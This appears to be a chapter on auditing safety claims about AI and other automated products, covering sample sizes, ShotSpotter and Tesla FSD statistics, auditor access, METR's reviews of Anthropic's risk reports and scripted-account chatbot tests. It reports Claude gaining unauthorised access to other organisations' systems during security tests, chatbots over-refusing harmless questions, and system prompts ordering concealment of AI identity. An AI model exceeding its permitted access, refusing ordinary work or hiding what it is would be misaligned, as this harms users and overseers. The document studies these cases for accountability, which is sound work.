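An auditor needs about 490 dangerous conversations with each version of Tern to detect an improvement in recall from 84% to 90%. Because the sample size depends on the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many conversations. Rare harms require far larger samples, such as about 23,500 users in each group to distinguish a rate of 2 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000. If a vendor runs 50 conversations with each version and reports "no significant decline in safety," it has shown very little, because a test that small would usually miss a six-point drop.

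### Many messages from a few accounts

All of these formulas assume independent trials, but repeated messages from one user are not independent. They share an age setting, a conversation history, a writing style and whatever the product has stored in memory. If Tern handles one message from an account well, it will probably handle the next one well too, so the second message adds less information.

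Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each account sends *m* messages and the correlation between results from the same account is ρ, then

effective sample = total messages / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Suppose an auditor sends 20 messages from each of 50 accounts and sees no failures. Treating the 1,000 messages as independent gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If results from the same account have a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, the effective sample is about 149, and the bound is 2%. The auditor cannot estimate the correlation from this test because every result is the same, so counting accounts is safer. No failures in 50 accounts means that up to 6% of similar accounts could have a failure over 20 messages. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to open more accounts and send fewer messages from each, unless the claim concerns long conversations.

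### ShotSpotter's alerts in New York

ShotSpotter is a gunshot detection system used by police in more than 170 places in the United States. Sensors around a city pick up loud sounds, software classifies them, and an employee of the company, SoundThinking, reviews the likely gunshots before police receive an alert. Since 2022 its contract with the New York City Police Department (NYPD) has set a performance target of 90%. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* of the contract gives the formula:

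performance = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed).

This measure resembles recall, except that its numerator counts every alert, even one set off by a firework, so false alarms raise the score. In February 2022 ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed 30 shootings that police knew of, so its score was 105/135, or 78%. Another 165 false alerts would have raised the score to 270/300, or 90%.

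The score depends on the customer reporting errors. A missed shooting counts only if the NYPD learns of it, for example from a 911 call or a patrol, and tells the company. Yet Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024), in *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*, write that more than 80% of gunfire is not reported to 911, which is the company's main argument for buying ShotSpotter. If police likewise knew of only one in five of the shootings missed in Manhattan that February, ShotSpotter actually missed 150 and its score was 41%.

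The Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, changed the denominator to alerts and asked how many led to a confirmed shooting. Confirmation required evidence such as shell casings, video, a witness, a victim or a 911 call. These were the results for June 2023:

| Result of police investigation | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
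| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

Across the eight months that the auditors sampled in 2022 and 2023, between 8% and 20% of alerts led to confirmed shootings.

SoundThinking board members Bratton and Morial and its chief executive, Clark, replied that an alert without immediate proof is not a false alarm, because people who fire guns leave the scene and sometimes pick up the casings. The NYPD made a similar objection and added that the count omits evidence found after the initial investigation. It also argued that officers deter crime just by arriving to investigate, Newsday reported.

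The objection about missing proof is strong, because the Comptroller's 13% is only a minimum for ShotSpotter's precision. If every unconfirmed alert was real gunfire, precision was (122 confirmed + 771 unconfirmed)/940, or 95%. A confidence interval around the 13%, from about 11% to 15%, would cover only sampling error. The much larger uncertainty, from 13% to 95%, comes from not knowing what 771 of the sounds were. The Comptroller's report is wrong to describe officers' time on these alerts as "wasted" shifts, because that assumes nobody had fired a gun.

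SoundThinking's own figure looks just as doubtful. Its leaders cite an outside review that found accuracy above 97% across all customers. If that figure means precision, New York could not have matched it in June 2023, even if every unconfirmed alert was gunfire. To narrow the range, an auditor could check a random sample of unconfirmed alerts against the recordings, nearby cameras and later police records. It would also help to have a comparison, most naturally the share of 911 calls about outdoor gunfire that police confirm by the same standard.

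SoundThinking's leaders also complained that the audit "measures the wrong thing", because ShotSpotter's purpose is to bring help quickly and save lives. The audit did compare response times, and found that in June 2023 police reached ShotSpotter alerts in an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds, against 5 minutes 28 seconds for 911 reports of outdoor gunfire. That is 1 minute 38 seconds faster, though publicly available data had put the difference at about five minutes. Neither the contract's score nor the confirmation rate measures whether the faster response saves lives.

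The New York City Comptroller later refused to register an extension of the contract. The announcement, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, cites breaches of procurement rules and repeats the audit's finding that the contract rewards over-reporting.

### Crashes per mile

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road. In July 2025 the company's chief financial officer described a car using it as "10x safer", and that November its chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed 85% fewer crashes, or roughly a sevenfold advantage, in a chart he showed shareholders. Both figures compare crashes per mile, which is a sensible measure, but a mile of motorway is much safer than a mile of city street, and drivers use these systems more on motorways.

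In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) worked out how much road type matters when judging the crash rate of Autopilot, Tesla's older system. Teslas on Autopilot had a 43% lower crash rate than Teslas driven by hand with safety features such as automatic braking. But 93% of the distance driven on Autopilot was on fast roads, which Goodall treated as freeways, compared with about 30% of the distance driven by hand. In a large study of ordinary drivers, crashes per mile were 2.01 times as frequent off the freeway as on it.

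A system with no effect on safety would therefore have a relative crash rate of

(0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) / (0.30 + 0.70 × 2.01) = 0.63.

When Goodall adjusted for road type, Autopilot's safety advantage shrank from 43% to 10%. Even if Autopilot had no effect on safety, it would appear 37% safer just because of where people used it.

Tesla has published much better data for FSD. Its *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting its application for approval in Europe, breaks down major collisions in North America from January to October 2025 by type of road. The last column of the table shows how many collisions there would have been over FSD's miles at the rate of Teslas driven by hand with active safety features.

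| Road | FSD miles (millions) | FSD collisions | FSD, per million miles | By hand, per million miles | Expected at by-hand rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 257 |
| Arterial | 201 | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 92 |
| Urban collector | 423 | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 321 |
| Local access | 82 | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 82 |
| All roads | 1,912 | 382 | 0.200 | 0.507 | 752 |

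FSD had 2.5 times fewer major collisions per mile (0.507/0.200) before accounting for road type. Comparing driving on the same types of road reduces this to 2.0 times (752/382). The difference is still large, and it appears on every type of road. Tesla also checked whether collisions clustered. Where they did, as in manual highway driving, it used a statistical model that gives wider intervals.

The dashboard lists factors that remain uncontrolled, including traffic, weather, time of day and the difficulty of the manoeuvre. Drivers can switch FSD off when a situation looks dangerous, and a crash that follows may then be attributed to the human. Tesla warns that its results are not causal estimates, but on its public website it calls the safety improvement "clear and undeniable".

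Much of the gap between 2 and 10 comes from what Tesla is compared with. Tesla's headline figures use an estimate for the average US vehicle, and Reuters (2026) found several mismatches in the comparison. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag or similar restraint deployed, but its estimate for the average vehicle used federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are milder. Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the federal road safety regulator, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, and Tesla's advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold. He did not conclude that FSD is three times safer, because other flaws remained. For example, the average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of most makes have better safety features.

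Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions, but it defends the method on its website. It argues that the towing data most closely match its own definition because they do not depend on injuries, and that comparing within its own fleet is more direct. Reuters points out that the same federal data record airbag deployments. Figures that Tesla released in February 2026 show how much the result depends on the comparator. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives one major collision per 2.2 million miles for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, and one per 660,000 miles for the US average. By this method, a Tesla is 3.3 times safer than the average vehicle even without FSD.

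A vendor can also change the comparison group after publishing its figures. In *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, Goodall (2024) used archived web pages to show that Tesla revised its past crash rates in January 2023, merging two categories of driving without Autopilot into one. In the old figures for the first quarter of 2020, the crash rate with Autopilot was 2.1 times lower than the rate for manual driving with active safety features. In the new figures, it was 3.0 times lower than the rate for all driving without Autopilot. Tesla said it had removed duplicates and events in which no airbag deployed, but Goodall found the merged rates hard to reconcile with the fact that drivers leave most safety features on.

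EVANNEX (2026), a blog for Tesla owners, reported that Tesla's FSD covered 41.9 million highway kilometres in five European countries without a collision, while Teslas driven by hand had 88 collisions in 429.3 million, and called FSD "8.5 times safer". A ratio can't be calculated from zero collisions, and 8.5 is roughly the number of collisions FSD would have had at the by-hand rate. The rule of three gives an upper bound of three collisions, so the data support an advantage of at least 2.9 times, which is still good. EVWire reported that the advantage on all roads together fell from 5.2 to 4.1 times as the distance grew from 65 to 102 million kilometres. Earlier tests by Tesla's engineers in Europe are much weaker evidence, because they covered only 793,000 miles. They had no collisions attributed to FSD, which is consistent with a rate as high as 3.8 per million miles, over seven times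 the by-hand rate for major collisions in North America.

Critics also make denominator errors. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, highlights 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. The deaths deserve investigation, but a record count is expected when use is growing quickly, and FSD's mileage had grown about 4.5 times from 2024 to 2025. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, questions Tesla's assumption that crashes are about three times as frequent off the highway, citing federal data in which rural driving has a higher rate than urban driving. But those data count deaths, which are more likely at high speed, and rural roads are not the same as highways. Koopman's suspicion is still fair, because Tesla took the ratio from its own manually driven cars and applied it to the whole country.

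The most recent figures come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), in a newsletter critical of Tesla. By November 2026, Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. From January to September, crashes with airbag deployments involving its driver-assistance systems rose to 536 on highways, up 160% from a year earlier, and to 414 on other roads, up 186%. Motorhead argues that crashes are growing faster than miles. This could be partly because city driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD's distance. At the 2025 rates in the table, that shift would raise the overall collision rate by about 7% even if FSD performed the same as before on each type of road. Even if the rate is worsening, the headline's claim that FSD is less safe than humans would need a comparison with a matched rate for human drivers.

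Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, provides a better model. It compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, for the same type of crash, and adjusts for the roads its taxis use. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, published human crash rates from police records in four states so that others can make the comparison. They report freeways and surface streets separately.

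Outsiders cannot do the same for Tesla without its cooperation. The federal regulator requires carmakers to report crashes that happen within 30 seconds of a driver-assistance system being in use, whereas Tesla's own statistics count only those within five seconds. But the regulator does not require carmakers to report how many miles the systems drive, as Senator Markey's office (2026) complained in a letter to the agency. An auditor who gets an independent count of crashes from the regulator therefore still has to get the mileage from Tesla to calculate a crash rate. Tesla also withholds many details of individual crashes as confidential, and its automatic reports can miss a crash that destroys the car's communications.

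## What auditors can see and what they are refused

As with Tesla's mileage, the records that would settle a claim often exist, but only the vendor has them. How much an auditor can conclude depends on how much access it has to the company, and sometimes on what the company will let it publish.

### Levels of access

An auditor with no help from the vendor has three sources of evidence. Public documents contain the claims and whatever evidence the vendor chose to release. An ordinary account shows the product as users see it. The API lets an auditor send thousands of messages cheaply, though the app may answer the same messages differently.

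The company holds the rest of the evidence. Developers write hidden instructions, called a system prompt, that the model receives before the user's first message, and set filters that block some messages and replies. Usage logs record what users typed and how the model replied. Internal tests and incident files show what the vendor knew and when. Employees can explain the files and describe decisions that nobody wrote down. Unlike an invited auditor, a regulator or court can demand any of this material and penalise false answers.

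For the claims about Tern, each level would allow the following:

| Access | What it can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the vendor's claims contradict each other or cite any evidence | Whether Tern works |
| Ordinary account | Whether Tern answers correctly, or alerts a parent, in conversations the auditor stages | How often real teenagers are in danger, and what parents do about alerts |
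| API | Capability claims about the model, using large samples | Alerts, links to parents and anything else the app adds |
| Hidden instructions and filter settings | Representation claims, such as whether the vendor told Tern to act as a friend | Whether Tern follows the instructions |
| Usage logs | How many alerts Tern sent, and whether it serves groups equally, if the logs identify them | Harm that happens away from the app |
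| Internal tests and incident files | Whether the vendor had substantiation when it made a claim | Failures the vendor never looked for |
| Staff interviews | Why the vendor chose a threshold or delayed a fix | Anything employees do not know or will not discuss |
| Compelled disclosure | Any claim that the vendor's records can settle | Claims about which the vendor kept no records |

Auditors with deeper access, such as to a company's incident files, still need to test the product as ordinary users. Using ordinary accounts, Common Sense Media's researchers found missed alerts in ChatGPT for Teens that might not have appeared in the company's incident files.

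Incident files can also be incomplete even when the vendor is trying to be thorough. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find them, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic noticed the omission only in August, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

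Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no further cases as serious. The scan found all four known incidents again, but this is weak evidence of high recall. A scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

Claims about training data are among the hardest to check from outside. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that nobody can tell by questioning a model whether people consented to the use of their data. California and the EU require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but an auditor would have to check whether the developer used the data listed and whether it listed all the data it used. The second check is much harder because the auditor has to guess what is missing.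 Shen and colleagues call this an enforcement gap, and expect some checks to begin only when a data worker or supplier complains that a disclosure is false.

### Reading the hidden instructions

A system prompt can reveal a vendor's intentions that testers often can't infer from the product's replies. For *AISPA* (2026), Lin, Zhu and colleagues examined system prompts from 88 commercial AI products and classified 3,249 instructions as protecting users or working against them. Nearly every product had at least one protective instruction, but about 40% also had at least one that worked against users, such as "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant". Another was to use personal information "subtly" and never reveal doing so. A tester with an ordinary account might notice the personalised answers without learning that the developer had ordered the concealment.

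The counts are less useful for ranking products. Anthropic's products averaged 62.3 protective instructions, while some developers' products averaged fewer than five, but a longer prompt has room for more instructions, and a model may behave safely without them. Lin and colleagues argue that better prompts could have reduced the harm in several well-known failures, including a companion chatbot that encouraged a suicidal teenager. That is plausible, but confirming it would require testing the products with the better prompts.

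### Contracts, bans and secrecy

Many vendors' terms of service forbid users to give false account details, collect replies automatically or try to get around safeguards. An adult who poses as a 13-year-old to test Tern's alerts may break all three rules. Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 proposal extended audit studies to software, and other researchers sued the US government over the risk of prosecution for this kind of work. In 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms to study discrimination was not a crime under the main US anti-hacking law. Companies could still sue for breach of contract or close the account.

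In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of researchers at New York University whose browser extension let volunteers share the political advertisements they saw. Facebook cited users' privacy and its earlier settlement with the FTC. An FTC official replied that the settlement did not prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research.

Bans can also distort results. If Tern's vendor bans the accounts that send the most alarming messages, the auditor's remaining data will come from milder conversations, which makes the product look safer. Rate limits mostly slow the audit down. If each account is limited to 80 messages a day, an auditor needs 50 accounts for five days to run 500 conversations of 40 messages each.

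Companies have better reasons for keeping some material private. Conversations with a chatbot can contain medical details, confessions and other people's names, and deleting the user's name does little to protect them if the rest of the text identifies them. Privacy law, especially in Europe, restricts sharing such records. Keeping system prompts secret is also partly justified, as Lin and colleagues accept, because attackers can use a published prompt to find weaknesses and competitors can copy it. These reasons justify controlling who sees the material, but not withholding it from every outsider.

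Even when a vendor welcomes an auditor, timing can prevent a full check. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release but could not verify how well the final configuration of its safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI gave access voluntarily, so the institute could not insist on another test.

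### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an unusually well documented case of privileged access. In the reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These claims concern danger to the public more than harm to individual users, but the reviews show how private evidence can change an auditor's opinion of a public safety claim.

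For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026), METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied heavily on non-public tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold them.

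The October 2026 review concerns misalignment, the risk that models act on aims their developers did not intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version also contained examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

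METR had much wider access for two reports it published on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff worked the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and saw data on test scores, computing power, headcount and employees' use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR's staff saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

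This access revealed a more precise private version of a public claim. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but concludes that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

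The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a score that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny, this score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's estimate therefore depended heavily on the rest of its judgement, much of which was based on evidence the public cannot see.

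Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Audits can involve less redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

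In a letter dated 4 December, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused to give a UK parliamentary committee the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). The letter concedes that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off.

In both the October and November reviews, private evidence made METR less confident in Anthropic's public account but did not change the conclusion that the risk was low. This is a good reason to be cautious about the public versions of other vendors' safety reports, though both reviews concern a single company that chose to let an auditor in.

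### Independence without payment

METR took no money from Anthropic for the November work but accepted free tokens, the units in which companies meter use of their models. It has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In the same post, Anthropic announces "employee-like access" for METR. Six METR employees received equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic could still require some redactions. An evaluator in that position hardly seems operationally independent, since it cannot do the work if the company withdraws its access.

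Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR also discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Financial auditors with similar ties might have to withdraw. Gyges wrote in September, before METR concluded that its host had plausibly crossed a safety threshold, a finding that a captured reviewer would have been unlikely to publish. But the argument about revocable access still holds, because readers could not tell if a reviewer had softened a criticism to keep its access.

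Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that "auditing" is the right word for such work. Companies do not make standardised claims about catastrophic risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. An auditor with privileged access can therefore offer only an expert opinion that the public must take on trust. Consumer claims are easier to verify. Whether Tern notified a parent has a definite answer, and an auditor could publish the count without helping a competitor.

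### Remedies and their costs

A proposed safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits and bans if they follow agreed rules, such as protecting users' data and reporting dangerous flaws privately first. Vendors object that an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Vendors could ask researchers to register, but could then choose friendly ones or give registered accounts special treatment. An independent body could instead approve researchers and keep their account names secret from the vendor until the test is over.

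Secure data rooms address privacy by having the auditor analyse the vendor's logs on a controlled computer and take away only totals, which someone checks for personal details. The weakness is that the vendor usually prepares the data. Facebook once gave academics a large dataset on how people shared web links, but omitted the US users whose political leanings it had not estimated, about half of its US users. The error came to light in 2021 after a researcher in Italy compared the data with figures Facebook had published elsewhere. An auditor in a data room therefore needs an independent total to check against, or the right to see how the vendor extracted the data.

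Lin and colleagues propose confidential review of hidden instructions before release, with certificates for prompts that meet a standard. Confidentiality would protect the prompts from competitors and most attackers. But developers can change a prompt in minutes, so a certificate could soon be out of date, and a dishonest vendor could submit one prompt and use another.

Cryptography could help with that last problem. After an audit, the vendor would publish a commitment, a short code computed from the model's files that would no longer match if anyone altered them. For a later conversation, the vendor would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the reply came from the files behind the code without revealing them. Proofs for large models take far more computing than the replies, so an auditor would request them only for randomly chosen conversations, which the vendor must not know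 in advance. If the vendor used a different model in 5% of conversations, 60 checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it.

A method that needs less computation uses special chips that sign a record of the software they are running, but it requires trust in the chip maker and whoever controls the hardware. In both methods the code must also cover the system prompt and filters, or the vendor could change the product without changing the model. Even a perfect proof would show only that families are using the version the auditor tested, which might still miss half of all dangerous conversations.

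### What the EU can demand

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers studying systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to minors or public health, can apply to a national regulator for access to a company's internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. The company can object that access would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but it must propose an alternative. A separate provision covers publicly accessible data and is also open to researchers at other non-profit bodies.

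These duties start four months after a company is notified of its designation. The Commission designated ChatGPT's search function in August, so the duties should apply to it from about the end of the year. It is not yet clear how much of a chatbot's activity counts as search. A teenager's conversation about self-harm may never involve a web search, and OpenAI could argue that records of it fall outside the designation. The Commission has stronger powers than researchers. It can demand information, inspect premises, order access to databases and algorithms, and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaching the Act.

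Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce its powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can request a developer's technical documentation and test results. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through an API or to the source code. Developers that refuse risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gives outside researchers no equivalent right.

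Neither law would help someone auditing Tern much if its vendor were a small company using another developer's model. The app would have too few users for the Digital Services Act's data rules to cover it, and the Commission's power to evaluate models would apply to the developer. The auditor would more likely go through national consumer authorities.

### What US regulators can compel

The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony from a company it suspects of deception, and ask a federal court to enforce the demand. It can therefore examine the evidence behind a vendor's claims. It can also order special reports from companies that it does not suspect of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, asking how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. State attorneys general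 have similar powers under their own consumer laws, and Texas investigated Pieces Technologies' error rates before the company settled. People who sue a vendor over an injury can also obtain its records through the courts.

No federal law gives US researchers a right like the one in Article 40. California requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but those reports concern catastrophic risks and would not include an alert that Tern failed to send. The FTC must keep most of what it collects confidential, so other auditors may see only what appears in a complaint, an order or a published study.

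## Testing the deployed product with scripted accounts

An auditor who cannot get a company's records can still test its deployed product with scripted accounts. The auditor runs each account in the role of a defined user, sending planned messages and saving the replies. The method resembles the early housing audits, but it tests a chatbot instead of a landlord. Many vendors' terms forbid it. A poorly designed test can make the product look better or worse than it is, so the auditor should settle the design before sending any messages.

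### Designing the test

The first step is to define the user, because a product may respond differently depending on the user's age, country or plan. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, created an account for "Mimi", a 13-year-old girl from Dublin. They made the account appear to be in Ireland and kept the default settings, except that they turned off the one that lets OpenAI learn from conversations, to keep harmful replies out of its training data. They ran the test on 16 September 2025. These details are specific enough for someone else to repeat the test.

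The accounts' messages are best based on real conversations, which an auditor can find in users' donated chats, complaints and court filings, and then reword to protect the people involved. Invented messages can bias the result either way. If the auditor's imaginary teenagers state their distress more plainly than real ones do, the danger will be easy for Tern to detect and its recall will look too high. If the auditor keeps only the messages that produced shocking replies in a trial run, Tern will look worse than it is. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and they acknowledge that their opening messages may not represent what users write.

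The script should include harmless conversations too. At McGill University, Steel, Owen and Bridgman tried to obtain harmful content from four chatbots for their *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026). Meta AI produced it in only 5% of conversations, one of the lowest rates in the audit, but its filter cut off 87% of the conversations, and many of the blocked messages were harmless. A chatbot that refused to discuss anything would produce no harmful content, so an auditor also needs to know how often the product refuses a pupil's ordinary questions about the same subject.

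The auditor then fixes and records the account's settings. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, which compared chatbot apps with their APIs, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) opened new accounts on the same plan for each company and turned off memory and chat history. They sent every question from the same network and started each one in a new chat. These controls stop one conversation from influencing the next, but most real users leave memory on. An auditor with enough time can run one set of tests with clean accounts and another with the default settings. Timing also matters for some features. OpenAI complained that testers of ChatGPT for Teens had not waited for the link to a parent's account. The testers could easily have answered this complaint with a record of when each link was made.

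Testers need to send each message several times because chatbots choose their words partly at random. Steel and colleagues ran most of their tests three times, and in 27% of cases the product produced the harmful content in some runs but not others. Some of that variation came from the program playing the user, which wrote new messages each time. But Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, sent ChatGPT identical multiple-choice questions three times and got inconsistent answers to as many as 21% of them. If Tern mishandles a message one time in three, a single try will miss the problem 67% of the time, and three tries will miss it 30% of the time.

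Repeating the same prompts cannot replace testing a wide range of them. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT replies to invented 13-year-olds were harmful. According to *AI Gave Them Harmful Advice Half the Time* (Vilcarino, 2025), the researchers played three teenagers with 20 fixed prompts each, so each of the 60 prompts received an average of 20 replies. If replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. The 1,200 replies then carry about as much information as 114 independent ones, and the margin of error is much wider than it would be for 1,200 independent replies. The finding may still be right. Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the group's conversations with the chatbot and described startlingly detailed plans for self-injury and drug use, according to PBS News'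 *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025).

An auditor comparing products or versions should send each one the same messages, the same number of times and at nearly the same moment. Wang and colleagues wrote software that held every session until all were ready, then sent the question to the apps and the APIs within seconds.

### Grading the replies

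The people who judge whether replies were harmful should not know which product or version wrote them, since a grader who expects the new model to be worse may read its replies less charitably. The auditor can hide the source by removing names and formatting and shuffling the replies. This is difficult when the tester also does the grading. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, research assistants pasted messages into the ChatGPT app and graded each answer as it arrived, so they knew which version they were using. The team also had GPT-5 grade the conversations, with instructions that did not name the model under test, and the main results were the same. That is reassuring, although GPT-5 was grading some of its own answers. Steel and colleagues avoided self-grading by using a model from a company whose products they were not auditing.

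At least two people should grade a sample independently, and the auditor should report how well they agreed. A simple percentage is misleading when harmful replies are rare. Suppose two graders read 100 of Tern's replies and each marks ten as harmful, but only five are the same. They agree on 90 replies, the five that both marked and the 85 that neither did. If they had each picked ten at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement expected by chance *p*ₑ:

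κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kirgis and colleagues' two human graders reached 0.42 across all eight behaviours they scored. They agreed well on whether ChatGPT had referred the user to outside help (0.73), but poorly on flattery (0.20) and harmful advice (0.13). The study's findings on referrals are therefore much more reliable than its findings on harmful advice.

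Careless grading usually hides differences between products. If graders catch a share *r* of the harmful replies and correctly clear a share *s* of the harmless ones, then

observed difference = (*r* + *s* − 1) × true difference.

With *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.9, a true gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 14, which favours the vendor of the worse product. The formula assumes that graders have the same error rates for every product. Graders who know the brands may create a gap that does not exist.

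### Long conversations and simulated users

Single-message tests are easy to match because both products receive identical text. In a longer conversation, their replies soon differ, and a second message that makes sense after one reply may not make sense after the other. The auditor can still send both products a fixed list of messages, which keeps the test matched but makes the conversation unnatural. Alternatively, a person or another model can play the user and respond to each reply. This makes the conversation flow better, but the two products no longer interact with exactly the same user.

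Long conversations are worth testing this way because a model's behaviour can change along the way. Kirgis and colleagues took 14 openings from an earlier benchmark and ran each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, in the app and through the API, for 56 conversations of 20 turns. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user willing to be led into delusional thinking. In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 recommended outside help about equally often overall. But GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less as the conversation went on, while GPT-5 did so less at first and more often until near the end. A five-turn test would have favoured GPT-4o, although a user who is becoming more deluded probably needs the advice more at turn 18.

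A chatbot can recommend seeking help and still produce harmful content in the same conversation. In Steel and colleagues' audit, the chatbots offered a helpline or similar resource in 49 of 84 conversations about self-harm, but in three of those 49 the chatbot also produced the harmful content in full. An auditor who counted every such offer as a success would have passed all three conversations.

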